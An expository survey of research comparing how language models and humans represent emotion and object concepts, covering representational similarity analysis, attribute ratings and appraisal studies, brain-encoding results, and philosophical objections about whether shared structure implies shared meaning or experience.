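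In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues repeated the analysis in two much smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The highest correlations with pleasantness across all layers were .76 and .83. Because these are maximum values, they may be somewhat inflated by chance, like the highest of the seven results in the emotion study. Pleasantness was prominent in Gemma's early layers and faded towards the end, whereas in Apertus it was absent from the early layers and appeared around the middle. A researcher who chose a single layer in advance could therefore find strong agreement in one model and little in the other.

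Arousal was less consistent. Its correlation reached .45 with stories written by Gemma but never exceeded .21 with stories by Apertus, whichever model's activations the researchers examined. The estimate therefore depends on the texts as well as the model. Arousal also had no significant human weight in the emotion study, so neither the model results nor the human results provide a secure basis for comparison.

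In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked two models to name the emotion in real comments from GoEmotions instead of generated stories. They then trained classifiers on the models' activations to tell pairs of emotions apart, and treated two emotions as farther apart when the classifier was more accurate. A two-dimensional map based on these distances matched human ratings of pleasantness and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

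The classifiers used only comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19 per cent of the total for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral, so the analysis favours cases where the model and the human raters already agreed. Two dimensions also fell far short of capturing all the differences between emotions, which were spread over roughly 17 dimensions in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral, though some of that spread is noise.

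*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 emotions in English and Chinese. The researchers described each emotion by internal features of Gemma and Llama models, and the main dimensions of the resulting spaces correlated with the same two attributes, pleasantness and arousal, in both languages. But they chose the words for each emotion from human word-association data, and they also gave the emotion labels to the method that found the dimensions. The model's side of the comparison therefore included human knowledge, as it did through the labels in the emotion study.

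### Sharper emotions

People and models can both separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and still disagree about what distinguishes guilt from shame. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tests for these finer differences with 270 everyday scenarios, each paired with one of 15 emotions. The researchers asked people and eight models to imagine that they had recently experienced the situation and felt, say, guilt, then to rate the situation on 17 appraisals, such as how fair it was and how much effort it required. They recruited 72 people in the United States and kept the data from 41, which left an average of 3.7 human ratings per scenario.

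Each scenario is then a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and each emotion is a cloud of 14 to 25 points. The researchers measured how far apart two clouds are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. They averaged this distance over all pairs of emotions. To measure the variety within an emotion, they split its scenarios in half at random and calculated the distance between the halves.

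| | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 |
| Models | 5.31–5.44 | 2.15–2.80 | 1.90–2.53 |
| Models with added noise | 5.17–5.31 | 2.96–3.43 | 1.51–1.80 |

For people, two different emotions are only 29 per cent further apart than two halves of the same emotion, but for the models they are about twice as far apart or more. Each model's appraisals are much the same from one guilt scenario to another, while people's vary a good deal with the situation.

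The last row shows a test of whether noise explains the difference. Each human score is the average of a few people who disagree, which scatters the points. When the researchers added a similar amount of noise to the models' ratings, the gap in the ratio shrank by about 60 per cent on average (a new calculation from the published ratios). A second check adjusted the human ratio instead. With an unlimited number of raters, it would be an estimated 1.39, still below every model's. The difference remains in both checks, but its size depends heavily on which one is right. Each participant rated only about two scenarios per emotion, so the data can't show how varied guilt is for any one person.

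The differences between clouds also affect how well a classifier can identify an emotion from the appraisals. Its average F1 score was .26 with people's appraisals, .63 to .80 with the models', and .52 to .69 after the researchers added noise to the models' appraisals. Using people's appraisals, it misclassified half of the disgust scenarios as contempt and 47 per cent of the shame scenarios as guilt. With the models' appraisals, these figures were 17 and 23 per cent.

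*Too Categorical to be Human* also contains some of the few published figures on the relative importance of attributes. In people, a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion are on average 1.45 times as far apart as two emotions of the same kind. The figure for the models is 1.39 to 1.51, so pleasantness matters about equally to both. People and models differ more on responsibility. In people, emotions blamed on different parties, such as oneself or somebody else, are only 1.06 times as far apart as emotions blamed on the same party, which is not a significant difference. In the models the figure is 1.11 to 1.19. In a principal component analysis, people and models also agree on the most important attribute but differ on the second. The first component follows pleasantness in both, while the second mainly follows effort in people and responsibility in models.

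The researchers also collected something close to direct weights. They asked models and people how strongly each appraisal distinguishes one emotion from another, for 90 pairs of emotions, and compared the answers with the appraisals that separated each pair in the ratings. The rank correlation was between .24 and .55 for the models and .06 for people, which is not distinguishable from zero. People may be poor judges of what separates their own emotions, but unreliable judgments could also explain part of the low figure, because only about five people judged each pair and the noise correction covered only the appraisals of scenarios. The models' higher correlations don't necessarily show insight, since a model could draw on the same standard associations in both tasks.

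For every emotion, the eight models also resembled one another more than eight random groups of people did. Models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies, so the researchers suggested that shared training data is the cause. Each human group had about five people, and five people rate at most 150 of the 270 scenarios, so the groups should differ a good deal by chance alone. The result therefore depends on how well the study controlled for sampling noise.

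### Knowing an attribute and mentioning it

Emotions might be a special case, because people argue about them more than about flowers. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words of all sorts on 18 attributes, and compared the ratings with two large surveys of people. Seven attributes, including pleasantness, arousal and size, don't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, and five concern actions with a part of the body, such as how much one experiences a flower by moving the torso.

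For each attribute, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings did. They found no evidence that the model's match was worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group of attributes, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six of these results for the senses and actions came from GPT-4.

Agreeing with a person as well as another person does is an easier standard than it sounds. Suppose two people's ratings of arousal correlate .36. Each person's ratings would then correlate .60, the square root of .36, with the average of a very large group, because averaging cancels out individual differences. A model whose ratings also correlated .60 with the average would typically correlate .36 with any one person, matching the agreement between two people, but would account for only 36 per cent of the variation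 in the average. A model whose ratings correlate more strongly with the average than individuals' ratings do can resemble individuals more than they resemble one another, as GPT-3.5 did for pleasantness.

The decline from senses to actions also varies more between models than the counts show. Xu and colleagues ran an RSA that combined all the attributes in each group. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was only 0.13 standard deviations lower for the senses than for the first group, but 1.87 lower for actions. For the two Google models, it was more than two standard deviations lower for both senses and actions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Controlling for concreteness, which accounted for about a fifth of the agreement in the study of German nouns, barely changed the pattern of correlations.

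Of the six senses, interoception is especially relevant to emotion. It is the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, such as a racing heart. On this attribute, GPT-4 was only 0.11 standard deviations worse than another person, while the other three models were between 1.84 and 4.06 worse. A model could therefore match people's ratings of how pleasant a word is but be much less accurate about which bodily sensations go with it.

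All these ratings come from questions that name the attribute. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", without naming an attribute. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and bodily experience, internal states and emotions, social content, and word associations. For each category, they correlated its share of the models' answers with its share of people's answers across the nouns.

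The best model's average correlation with people was about .38, compared with an estimated .97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the corresponding figures were .37 and .92. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, as in the study of appraisals. Another language model sorted most of the responses into categories, but when two of the researchers re-sorted a sample by hand, the correlations changed by only about .01.

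In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named attributes, and the best of them came within about .1 of the human level. So a model can rate "art" as strongly related to emotion and still seldom mention emotion when it describes art. This is similar to the difference between a rating and a weight, but not identical, because what people mention partly reflects what is easy to put into words, as in Tversky's experiment with vehicles.

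### Choosing the odd one out

Similarity choices don't rely on named attributes or spoken descriptions. For their main experiment, Du and colleagues used 4.7 million sets of three that people had already judged, drawn from 1,854 objects such as almonds and satellites. They gave the same sets to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs.

A computer program then searched for the attributes behind each system's choices. It gives every object a score of zero or more on each of a limited number of attributes, and defines the similarity of objects i and j as

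s(i, j) = Σ xᵢₐxⱼₐ

where xᵢₐ is the score of object i on attribute a. The probability that l is the odd one out among i, j and l is

P = e^s(i, j) / [e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, l) + e^s(j, l)]

If an almond and a walnut each score 2 on a food attribute and a satellite scores 0, the nuts have a similarity of 4. If the satellite has nothing in common with them, the other two similarities are 0, and the satellite is the odd one out with a probability of .96. The program adjusts the scores until they predict the actual choices as well as possible. Researchers don't supply a list of attributes but name them afterwards by looking at which objects score highest, so this method can pick up attributes that a study like Li and colleagues' would leave out.

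Du and colleagues kept 66 attributes for each system. Of these, 31 in GPT-3.5 and 42 in Gemini correlated above .4 with a human attribute. That is a lenient threshold, since two attributes that correlate at .4 share only 16 per cent of their variance. All three systems had attributes for food, animals and technology. People also had attributes for red, white and black, which both models lacked. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, which was given only descriptions, but Gemini was given the photographs and still had no attributes for specific colours. The models split some human attributes more finely, with separate ones for vegetables or livestock.

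The models also seemed to rely on fewer attributes at a time. Between 3 and 8 attributes per object were enough to preserve almost all of GPT-3.5's predictive performance, and between 2 and 10 were enough for Gemini, compared with 7 to 13 for people. Similarly, in the study of appraisals, a classifier needed the equivalent of 2.8 to 4.0 appraisals to tell two emotions apart using the models' ratings, but 9.1 using people's. Both results fit the idea that models compare things in a simpler way. But the human data combine many people, over 12,000 for the objects, and if each person relied on a few different attributes, the group would appear to rely on many.

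### Predicting the brain without matching it

Du and colleagues also compared the attributes with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and the result depended on the method. With RSA, GPT-3.5's attributes matched the scans about 60 per cent as well as people's attributes did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. With an encoding model, which predicts the activity of each small part of the brain from a weighted sum of the attributes, the figures were about 90 and nearly 100 per cent.

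An encoding model chooses its own weights, whereas RSA takes the proportions as it finds them. Suppose activity in a brain region varies three times as much with pleasantness as with fairness, while a language model's activations vary equally with both. An encoding model can multiply pleasantness by three and predict the brain perfectly. In RSA, differences in pleasantness contribute nine times as much as fairness to the squared distances in the brain, but only equally in the model. If the two kinds of difference are equally variable and unrelated, the correlation between the squared distances is

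(9 × 1 + 1 × 1) / [√(9² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)] = .78

Du and colleagues' results are what we would expect if GPT-3.5 represented roughly the same concept attributes as people do but weighted them differently, though other differences between the methods could also contribute.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a similar split in people listening to stories. They measured the magnetic fields of a speaker's brain while the speaker told eight stories, then those of 22 listeners' brains while they heard a recording of the stories. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten attributes, including emotion, space and animacy (how much a word has to do with living things). The researchers used the ratings to estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity that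 followed each attribute, then tested how well this part predicted the listeners' brain activity.

The models' ratings predicted the activity shared by speaker and listeners about as well as the human ratings did, but the relations between the attributes differed. For example, emotional words and words about social life may produce similar patterns of shared activity according to human ratings but not according to a model's. The largest differences involved animacy, emotion and socialness. The difference for emotion is surprising because the emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, so it measured something close to pleasantness, on which models and people usually agree. The study had only one speaker, and the same attributes might not stand out with another.

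### Do newer and larger models agree more?

GPT-3.5 and the other models that Xu and Du tested are now several generations old, and some of the gaps they found may have closed. Whether newer and larger models are more like people depends on what researchers measure:

| Study | Measure | Newer or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | ratings of words | GPT-4 did as well as a person on 13 of 18 attributes, GPT-3.5 on 4 |
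| Hong and colleagues | ratings of words | agree more on most attributes, but not clearly on emotion or animacy |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | ratings of nouns | agree more |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | freely listed properties | do not reliably agree more |
| *Too Categorical to be Human* | appraisals of situations | separate emotions even more sharply |

Agreement with people improves with scale for ratings, but not for the other measures here. In the experiment with freely listed properties, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the most capable models tested, scored only .30, .26 and .26. In the study of appraisals, the three newest models had the highest ratios of between-emotion to within-emotion distance, from 2.40 to 2.53, furthest from the human ratio of 1.29. The evidence for this last trend is weak, because after the researchers added noise, one of the three, GPT-5.6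 Luna, had a ratio of 1.66, lower than the 1.72 of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of what makes a model human-like, comparing 77 open models. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, drawn from 128 objects such as a lion and a banjo. The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, shifted and scaled that space to fit one based on people's choices. They measured agreement as the share of variation in the human space that the fitted model space explained. The highest share was about .5.

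Larger models agreed more with people (a correlation of .45), but size explained nothing further once the analysis accounted for other ways in which large and small models tend to differ. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of agreement. Some of this effect may come from how the models were tested, because a model without such training may understand the objects but answer the question badly. Agreement also correlated .68 with scores on a test of following instructions, which fits that explanation.

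Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images as well as text. In the joint analysis, models with image training did slightly worse, though the sample included few of them. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was trained on images, improved on the text-only GPT-3.5 mainly for attributes related to vision. How closely an attribute was related to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between these two models, but only 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings can be true, because better knowledge of visual attributes need not change which attributes a model uses to compare objects. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than image training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training.

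Instruction tuning also drew objects of the same category closer together in the 77 models and pushed different categories further apart, which made the models more like people. For emotions, however, models differ from people in having tighter and better separated categories. The study of appraisals traced this difference in one family of models, OLMo 3, to training before instruction tuning. Variety within each emotion was already low after the initial training on text, and the separation between emotions grew most during a middle stage that used a lot of reasoning material. Instruction tuning and other late training then changed little. Sharper categories may suit objects such as lions and banjos, which people rarely confuse, better than emotions such as guilt and shame, which people often describe similarly.

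## What kind of sameness could agreement establish?

Models can rate words much as people do and still distinguish guilt from shame more sharply. The claim that a model organises concepts as people do can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. The claim could mean at least six things, listed here from weakest to strongest with fairness as the example.

| Conclusion | What it would mean for fairness | Evidence needed beyond a correlation of weights |
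|---|---|---|
| same ranking of attributes | fairness comes equally high on both lists | new attributes and new raters |
| same similarity structure | fair and unfair emotions lie equally far apart for both | matching distances between concepts, including new ones |
| same features in use | both rely on fairness itself to tell anger from sadness | changing only fairness has the same effect on both |
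| same mechanism | both process fairness in the same steps | matching intermediate steps, errors and effects of damage |
| same meaning | "unfair" means the same to both | a theory of what gives inner states their meaning, and evidence that both systems satisfy it |
| same experience | unfairness feels the same to both | evidence that the model feels anything, and a theory linking structure to feeling |

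The correlation of .473 in the emotion study is direct evidence only about the ranking of attributes. The order of the table is rough, because a stronger conclusion doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, two people can mean the same thing by "anger" even if fairness matters more to one of them.

### Equal weights, different positions

Suppose a person and a model both give pleasantness and arousal a weight of 1 each. They agree about joy and fear but disagree about surprise, because the person thinks of birthday parties and the model learned mostly from texts about nasty shocks.

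| Emotion | Person (pleasantness, arousal) | Model (pleasantness, arousal) |
|---|---|---|
| joy | 9, 7 | 9, 7 |
| fear | 2, 9 | 2, 9 |
| surprise | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |

If we add up the differences, surprise is 3 points from joy and 6 from fear for the person, but 7 from joy and 2 from fear for the model. So surprise is most like joy for the person and most like fear for the model, even though the weights are identical.

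Li and colleagues' method makes this less likely. They used people's ratings to find the pleasantness neurons, so those neurons must space the 27 emotions roughly as people do. But when they selected 4,000 neurons, almost 33,000 others remained, and these may space the emotions differently without affecting the list of weights. Checking this requires comparing the whole dissimilarity matrices. In the earlier version of the preprint, that comparison gave a tau of .267 between RoBERTa and people. Ignoring ties, about 63 per cent of pairs of dissimilarities were in the same order in both, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

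Even if two matrices are identical, one set of ratings could be the reverse of the other. If we replace each of the person's pleasantness ratings with 10 minus that rating, joy gets 1, surprise 3 and fear 8. Each emotion moves to the opposite side of the scale, but every distance stays the same, so RSA cannot detect the reversal.

### When does a shared structure count?

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman pointed out that in any collection of things, one can find relations that have any structure the number of things allows. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that Russell's view would then leave us nothing to discover by observation except how many things there are.

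We could name four coats on a rack joy, gratitude, sadness and fear, and define the "gap" between two coats as the dissimilarity people see between the emotions they are named after. The coats would then have exactly the same structure as people's judgments, but only because of how we defined the gap. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, raises the same difficulty for theories of representation. He points out that an isomorphism, or one-to-one pairing that preserves relations, exists between any two sets of the same size.

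RSA avoids the extreme version of this problem. Researchers choose the relation in advance, such as the straight-line distance between activations, and pair grief with grief and joy with joy, so the 351 distances could fail to match people's. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, draws a similar distinction between two readings of Russell. On one reading, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, which tells us no more than the number of objects. On the other, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, which tells us a great deal even if we cannot tell which objects they are.

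Researchers still have some of the freedom that makes Newman's result possible, because they can choose the measure, the layer and the neurons. It is much easier to find a match by searching 36,864 neurons for those that match an attribute than by comparing a single matrix chosen in advance.

Shea answers the difficulty by arguing that a structure helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat plans a route by following these links, its success depends on how well they match the layout of the ground, whereas nothing depends on the match between the coats and the emotions.

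Artiga (2026) lists Shea among the defenders of structuralism, the view that using such a correspondence is what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Structuralists contrast these mechanisms with detectors. A smoke alarm responds to smoke but does not use relations between its own states to track relations between fires.

By this standard, the ablations in the emotion study don't show that RoBERTa uses the distances that match people's ratings. It might use its fairness neurons only as detectors, and the distances could be a by-product. To test this, researchers could move RoBERTa's state for grief part of the way towards its state for remorse and measure how much more often it answers "yes" to comments that express remorse. If they repeated this for many pairs of emotions and the distances predicted the size of the effect, RoBERTa would be using the structure it shares with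 people.

Showing that both systems use the same features also requires an experiment on people. Participants could read pairs of stories that differ only in whether an outcome was fair, and say whether the character felt angry or sad. If changing the outcome's fairness shifted people's answers and the model's by similar amounts across many different stories, both would probably be relying on fairness.

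### From matching distances to mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce something, such as the recognition of an object or an emotion. Neuroscientists often use RSA to argue that an artificial network and the brain share a mechanism. One objection is that the result depends on how they measure distance, and that each measure rests on a different assumption about the mechanism.

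Suppose a network has two neurons, with activations of 1 and 2 for annoyance, 3 and 6 for anger, and 2 and 1 for sadness. Annoyance is closer to sadness in straight-line distance, at 1.4 compared with 4.5 for anger. But annoyance and anger lie in the same direction from zero, while sadness lies 37 degrees away, so annoyance and anger are identical by a measure based on angles. The straight-line distance is the relevant measure if later stages of the network respond to the overall level of activity, and the angle is relevant if they respond only to the relative activity of the two neurons. Researchers cannot use RSA to determine which kind of network they have.

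The choice of measure can change a scientific conclusion. In 2014, Ramírez and colleagues scanned the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. With a correlation-based measure, the data supported the hypothesis that each neuron responds best to one view. With straight-line distances, the data fitted equally well with a hypothesis from a rival theory of how people recognise faces, that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left or right.

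Researchers seldom test which measure is relevant to the task. They could begin by checking whether networks that a measure rates as similar also make similar errors. Until they do, a high RSA score does not show which mechanism a network and the brain share.

A network might still show how the brain could work without showing how it actually works. But a good account of this kind narrows the possibilities. In 1971, Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that neighbourhoods can become segregated merely because people prefer not to be in a minority. This gave people studying segregation a specific cause to look for. Image networks offer less guidance, because the same network can seem to depend on the overall level of activity under one measure but not under another. Designers also choose many of the networks' features for engineering reasons, and some networks have 8 layers while others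 have 200.

Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, defends RSA as a deliberately simplified model. One could in principle predict the next screen of a computer chess game from the state of every pixel, but it is far more efficient to think in terms of knights and pawns. This description leaves out detail to bring out a pattern that supports predictions. For Kieval, clusters in a dissimilarity matrix are simplified pictures of such causal patterns, and RSA tests whether two systems share them. If they do, we can learn about the brain from experiments on the network. Systems that have to solve similar tasks should often share patterns, even if their parts are very different.

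One result that Kieval cites fits this account well. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 models with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of people and monkeys. A network that had learned to classify images matched the recordings better than models designed to imitate the visual system.

Kieval accepts that researchers' choices affect the result. In another analysis of the same brain region, the grouping of faces and bodies almost disappeared when the researchers included 10,000 points in the brain instead of only the most responsive ones. Kieval considers such choices legitimate if theory and evidence support them. A good example is an experiment by Martin and colleagues, who used objects such as hairdryers, guns and hairbrushes. A hairdryer looks like a gun but is used more like a hairbrush. Across the objects, similarity in appearance and similarity in meaning were not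 significantly correlated, so the researchers could look for each separately. They found both in the perirhinal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

The defence is right that an explanation can leave out detail, but matching matrices are weak evidence of a shared causal pattern, as the mimic effect shows. Dujmović and colleagues matched a network to monkey recordings, yet the network fails without an artificial patch that the monkeys never saw. Researchers therefore need to test directly whether a model meets Kieval's own standard, that experiments on the model should carry over to the brain.

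The emotion study cannot directly compare the mechanisms in RoBERTa and in people, because Li and colleagues measured internal activity in RoBERTa but only collected ratings from people. Researchers could still use the model to make predictions about people. For example, if RoBERTa tends to mistake anger for sadness when its fairness neurons are off, people should make the same mistake when a story leaves out who was to blame. Several unusual predictions of this kind, made in advance and confirmed, would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than a higher correlation between weights.

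### Does a similar position mean the same thing?

The method behind RSA came out of a dispute about meaning. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a network's possible patterns of activation form a space, and that concepts are similar when their positions in it are close. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this comparison works only within a single space. To compare your concept of anger with mine, we would first have to know that our spaces have the same dimensions. If one dimension is fairness, we would have to know whether fairness means the same thing to both of us, and the theory was supposed to answer that kind of question.

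In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that we don't need to match the dimensions. They instead correlated the distances within each space, as RSA does. Kieval notes that the original RSA paper cites their work as an inspiration.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of the light in one of three numerical codes, and others received only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. Laakso and Cottrell compare these four codes to the different sense organs of different species. The distances between colours had correlations above .87 between networks with the same code and above .8 between networks with different codes for the light. The correlations were somewhat lower when one network used the list numbers. In a second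 experiment, networks with between 3 and 10 neurons in the middle layer had an average correlation of .93 with one another when they used the same code.

These results show that networks with different numbers of neurons can have similar distances. The evidence about different senses is weaker. The distances between samples were already correlated across the three codes for the light, almost perfectly between two of them and at about .6 with the third. All the networks also learned the same five colour names, which could have made them more alike, just as the emotion labels could have made RoBERTa more like people. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks with light measurements and networks with list numbers was only about .3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time.

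Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, because the dimensions of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are neurons, whereas the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties such as fairness. The method shows how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but not how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

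Suppose two people agree about how hard, how dark and how heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are rather animate. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say how similar their concepts of a rock are. They see the same problem when people share dimensions but weight them differently. One person might think that being well read matters for philosophers but not for engineers, while another thinks the opposite. Any study that gives each attribute a single weight could miss this disagreement, because averaging over the two professions would give both people the same weight for being well read.

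A concept can also have the same position in two people's representational spaces when the dimensions of those spaces are different attributes. In an example from *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, one person thinks of dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another thinks of them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs are low on the first dimension and medium on the second in both spaces.

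Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be enough. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Someone who wants a diamond usually won't accept an imitation, however similar it is. To explain what people do, we often need to know exactly what they want or believe.

Fodor and Lepore's doubts about similarity do not threaten psychologists who want to know which emotions people find alike. The question of what makes dimensions the same is harder to avoid. Li and colleagues name the dimensions after people's ratings, but even a neuron whose activity tracks fairness perfectly may not represent what people mean by fairness. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to rely on causal links between representations and the world to give the dimensions their meaning. RoBERTa is linked to unfair treatment only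 through text. Whether that link is enough to give its dimensions the same meaning depends on which theory of meaning is correct, and a larger correlation would not settle the question.

Experiences are even harder to compare. Laakso and Cottrell said at the start that we may be able to compare neural representations even if we cannot compare experiences. Their networks grouped colours much as people do, but it would be rash to conclude that a network with three neurons in its middle layer sees red. Similar structure doesn't establish similar experience even between two people, as the reversed pleasantness ratings show. If everything one person found pleasant felt unpleasant to the other, and the reverse, the distances among one person's feelings could still match the distances among the other's.

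### What a model can inherit from language

Two systems can agree because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same source. RoBERTa learned from text that people wrote. If fairness matters to people when they think about anger, they will mention it when they write about anger, and a model trained on their writing can learn that connection. People's judgments may also come partly from what they have read and heard. Language would then be a common cause that explains the agreement, and the agreement would still be real.

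If the agreement has a common cause, the model and people really would share weights, unlike in a false match caused by noisy ratings or a single dominant attribute. So if the .473 holds up, the common-cause reading supports Li and colleagues' claim that knowledge from language is "sufficient, at least in principle" to tell emotions apart.

Researchers could test whether a model picks up people's attribute weights through text by training the same kind of model on text from two communities that weight attributes differently. If each model matched its own community better than the other, the weights must have come through the text, because a general tendency of all learning systems to favour pleasantness could not produce that result.

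Even if a model can learn adults' weights from text alone, that doesn't show that people learned them the same way. Someone who has only read about a city can agree with its residents about which districts are alike, but the residents learned this by living there. *The role of language in emotion* proposes that words help people first to acquire emotion concepts and later to support them. RoBERTa's agreement with adults tests neither claim, because it doesn't show how the adults acquired their weights. In *Conceptual knowledge increasingly supports emotion understanding as perceptual contribution declines with age*, Xie studied children between five and ten and found the shift that the title describes. RoBERTa never went through a stage of relying on perceiving faces, so even if it ends up with the same weights as adults, it learned them differently.

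People may also use their concepts differently from RoBERTa. When Lee and Satpute's participants judged emotion words, without any pictures or sounds to arouse emotion, activity in brain regions involved in sensation, movement and emotion, among others, carried information about the words. RoBERTa has nothing like a body to sense or move. The activity might be only a side effect of reading the words, but it is a reason to doubt that people use only the kind of knowledge found in text.

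Li and colleagues claim more than the common-cause reading supports when they write that human concepts of emotion are "inextricably linked" to the workings of knowledge derived from language. They connect the model with people by citing earlier findings that language models and the brain share some principles for processing language. Even if that is true, people could process the sentence "He cheated me" much as RoBERTa does and still understand the anger by recalling how it felt to be cheated. To find out how people acquire the weights, researchers would have to follow children as they learn emotion words and see whether the weights change with the language the children hear.

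### How much should agreement change our minds?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should give it afterwards:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The following calculation is new, and its probabilities are only illustrative. Take the hypothesis that a model and people organise emotions by the same attributes in the same proportions, and start with even odds, or a belief of 50 per cent. Suppose a positive correlation between weights has a probability of .7 if the hypothesis is true and .5 if it is false. The probability of .5 is high because noisy ratings, pleasantness and the emotion labels can all make the weights agree. The likelihood ratio is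 .7/.5 = 1.4, and belief rises to

.7 / (.7 + .5) = 58 per cent

Now suppose researchers run a controlled test with new raters, situations that separate pleasantness from fairness, and activations that don't depend on emotion labels. The test is demanding, so a model that does share people's structure passes with a probability of only .6. But a model that doesn't share it passes with a probability of .05. The ratio is 12, and belief rises to

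.6 / (.6 + .05) = 92 per cent

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive correlation | 1.4 | 58% | 13% |
| success in the controlled test | 12 | 92% | 57% |
| failure in the controlled test | .42 | 30% | 4% |

The controlled test is harder to pass but more informative, because false agreement rarely passes it. Eight independent results, each with a ratio of 1.4, would be needed to provide as much support as one success in the controlled test. Repeating the emotion study with the same ratings and labels would not produce independent results, because the same confounds could cause the correlation each time.

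Better tests of the weights would not help establish the strongest conclusions. The hypothesis that a model uses the same features as people and means the same by them predicts the same weights as the hypothesis that it uses the same features but means something else. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a high correlation does not change the odds between the two. The same is true of the hypotheses that a model feels anger and that it processes the same features without feeling anything.
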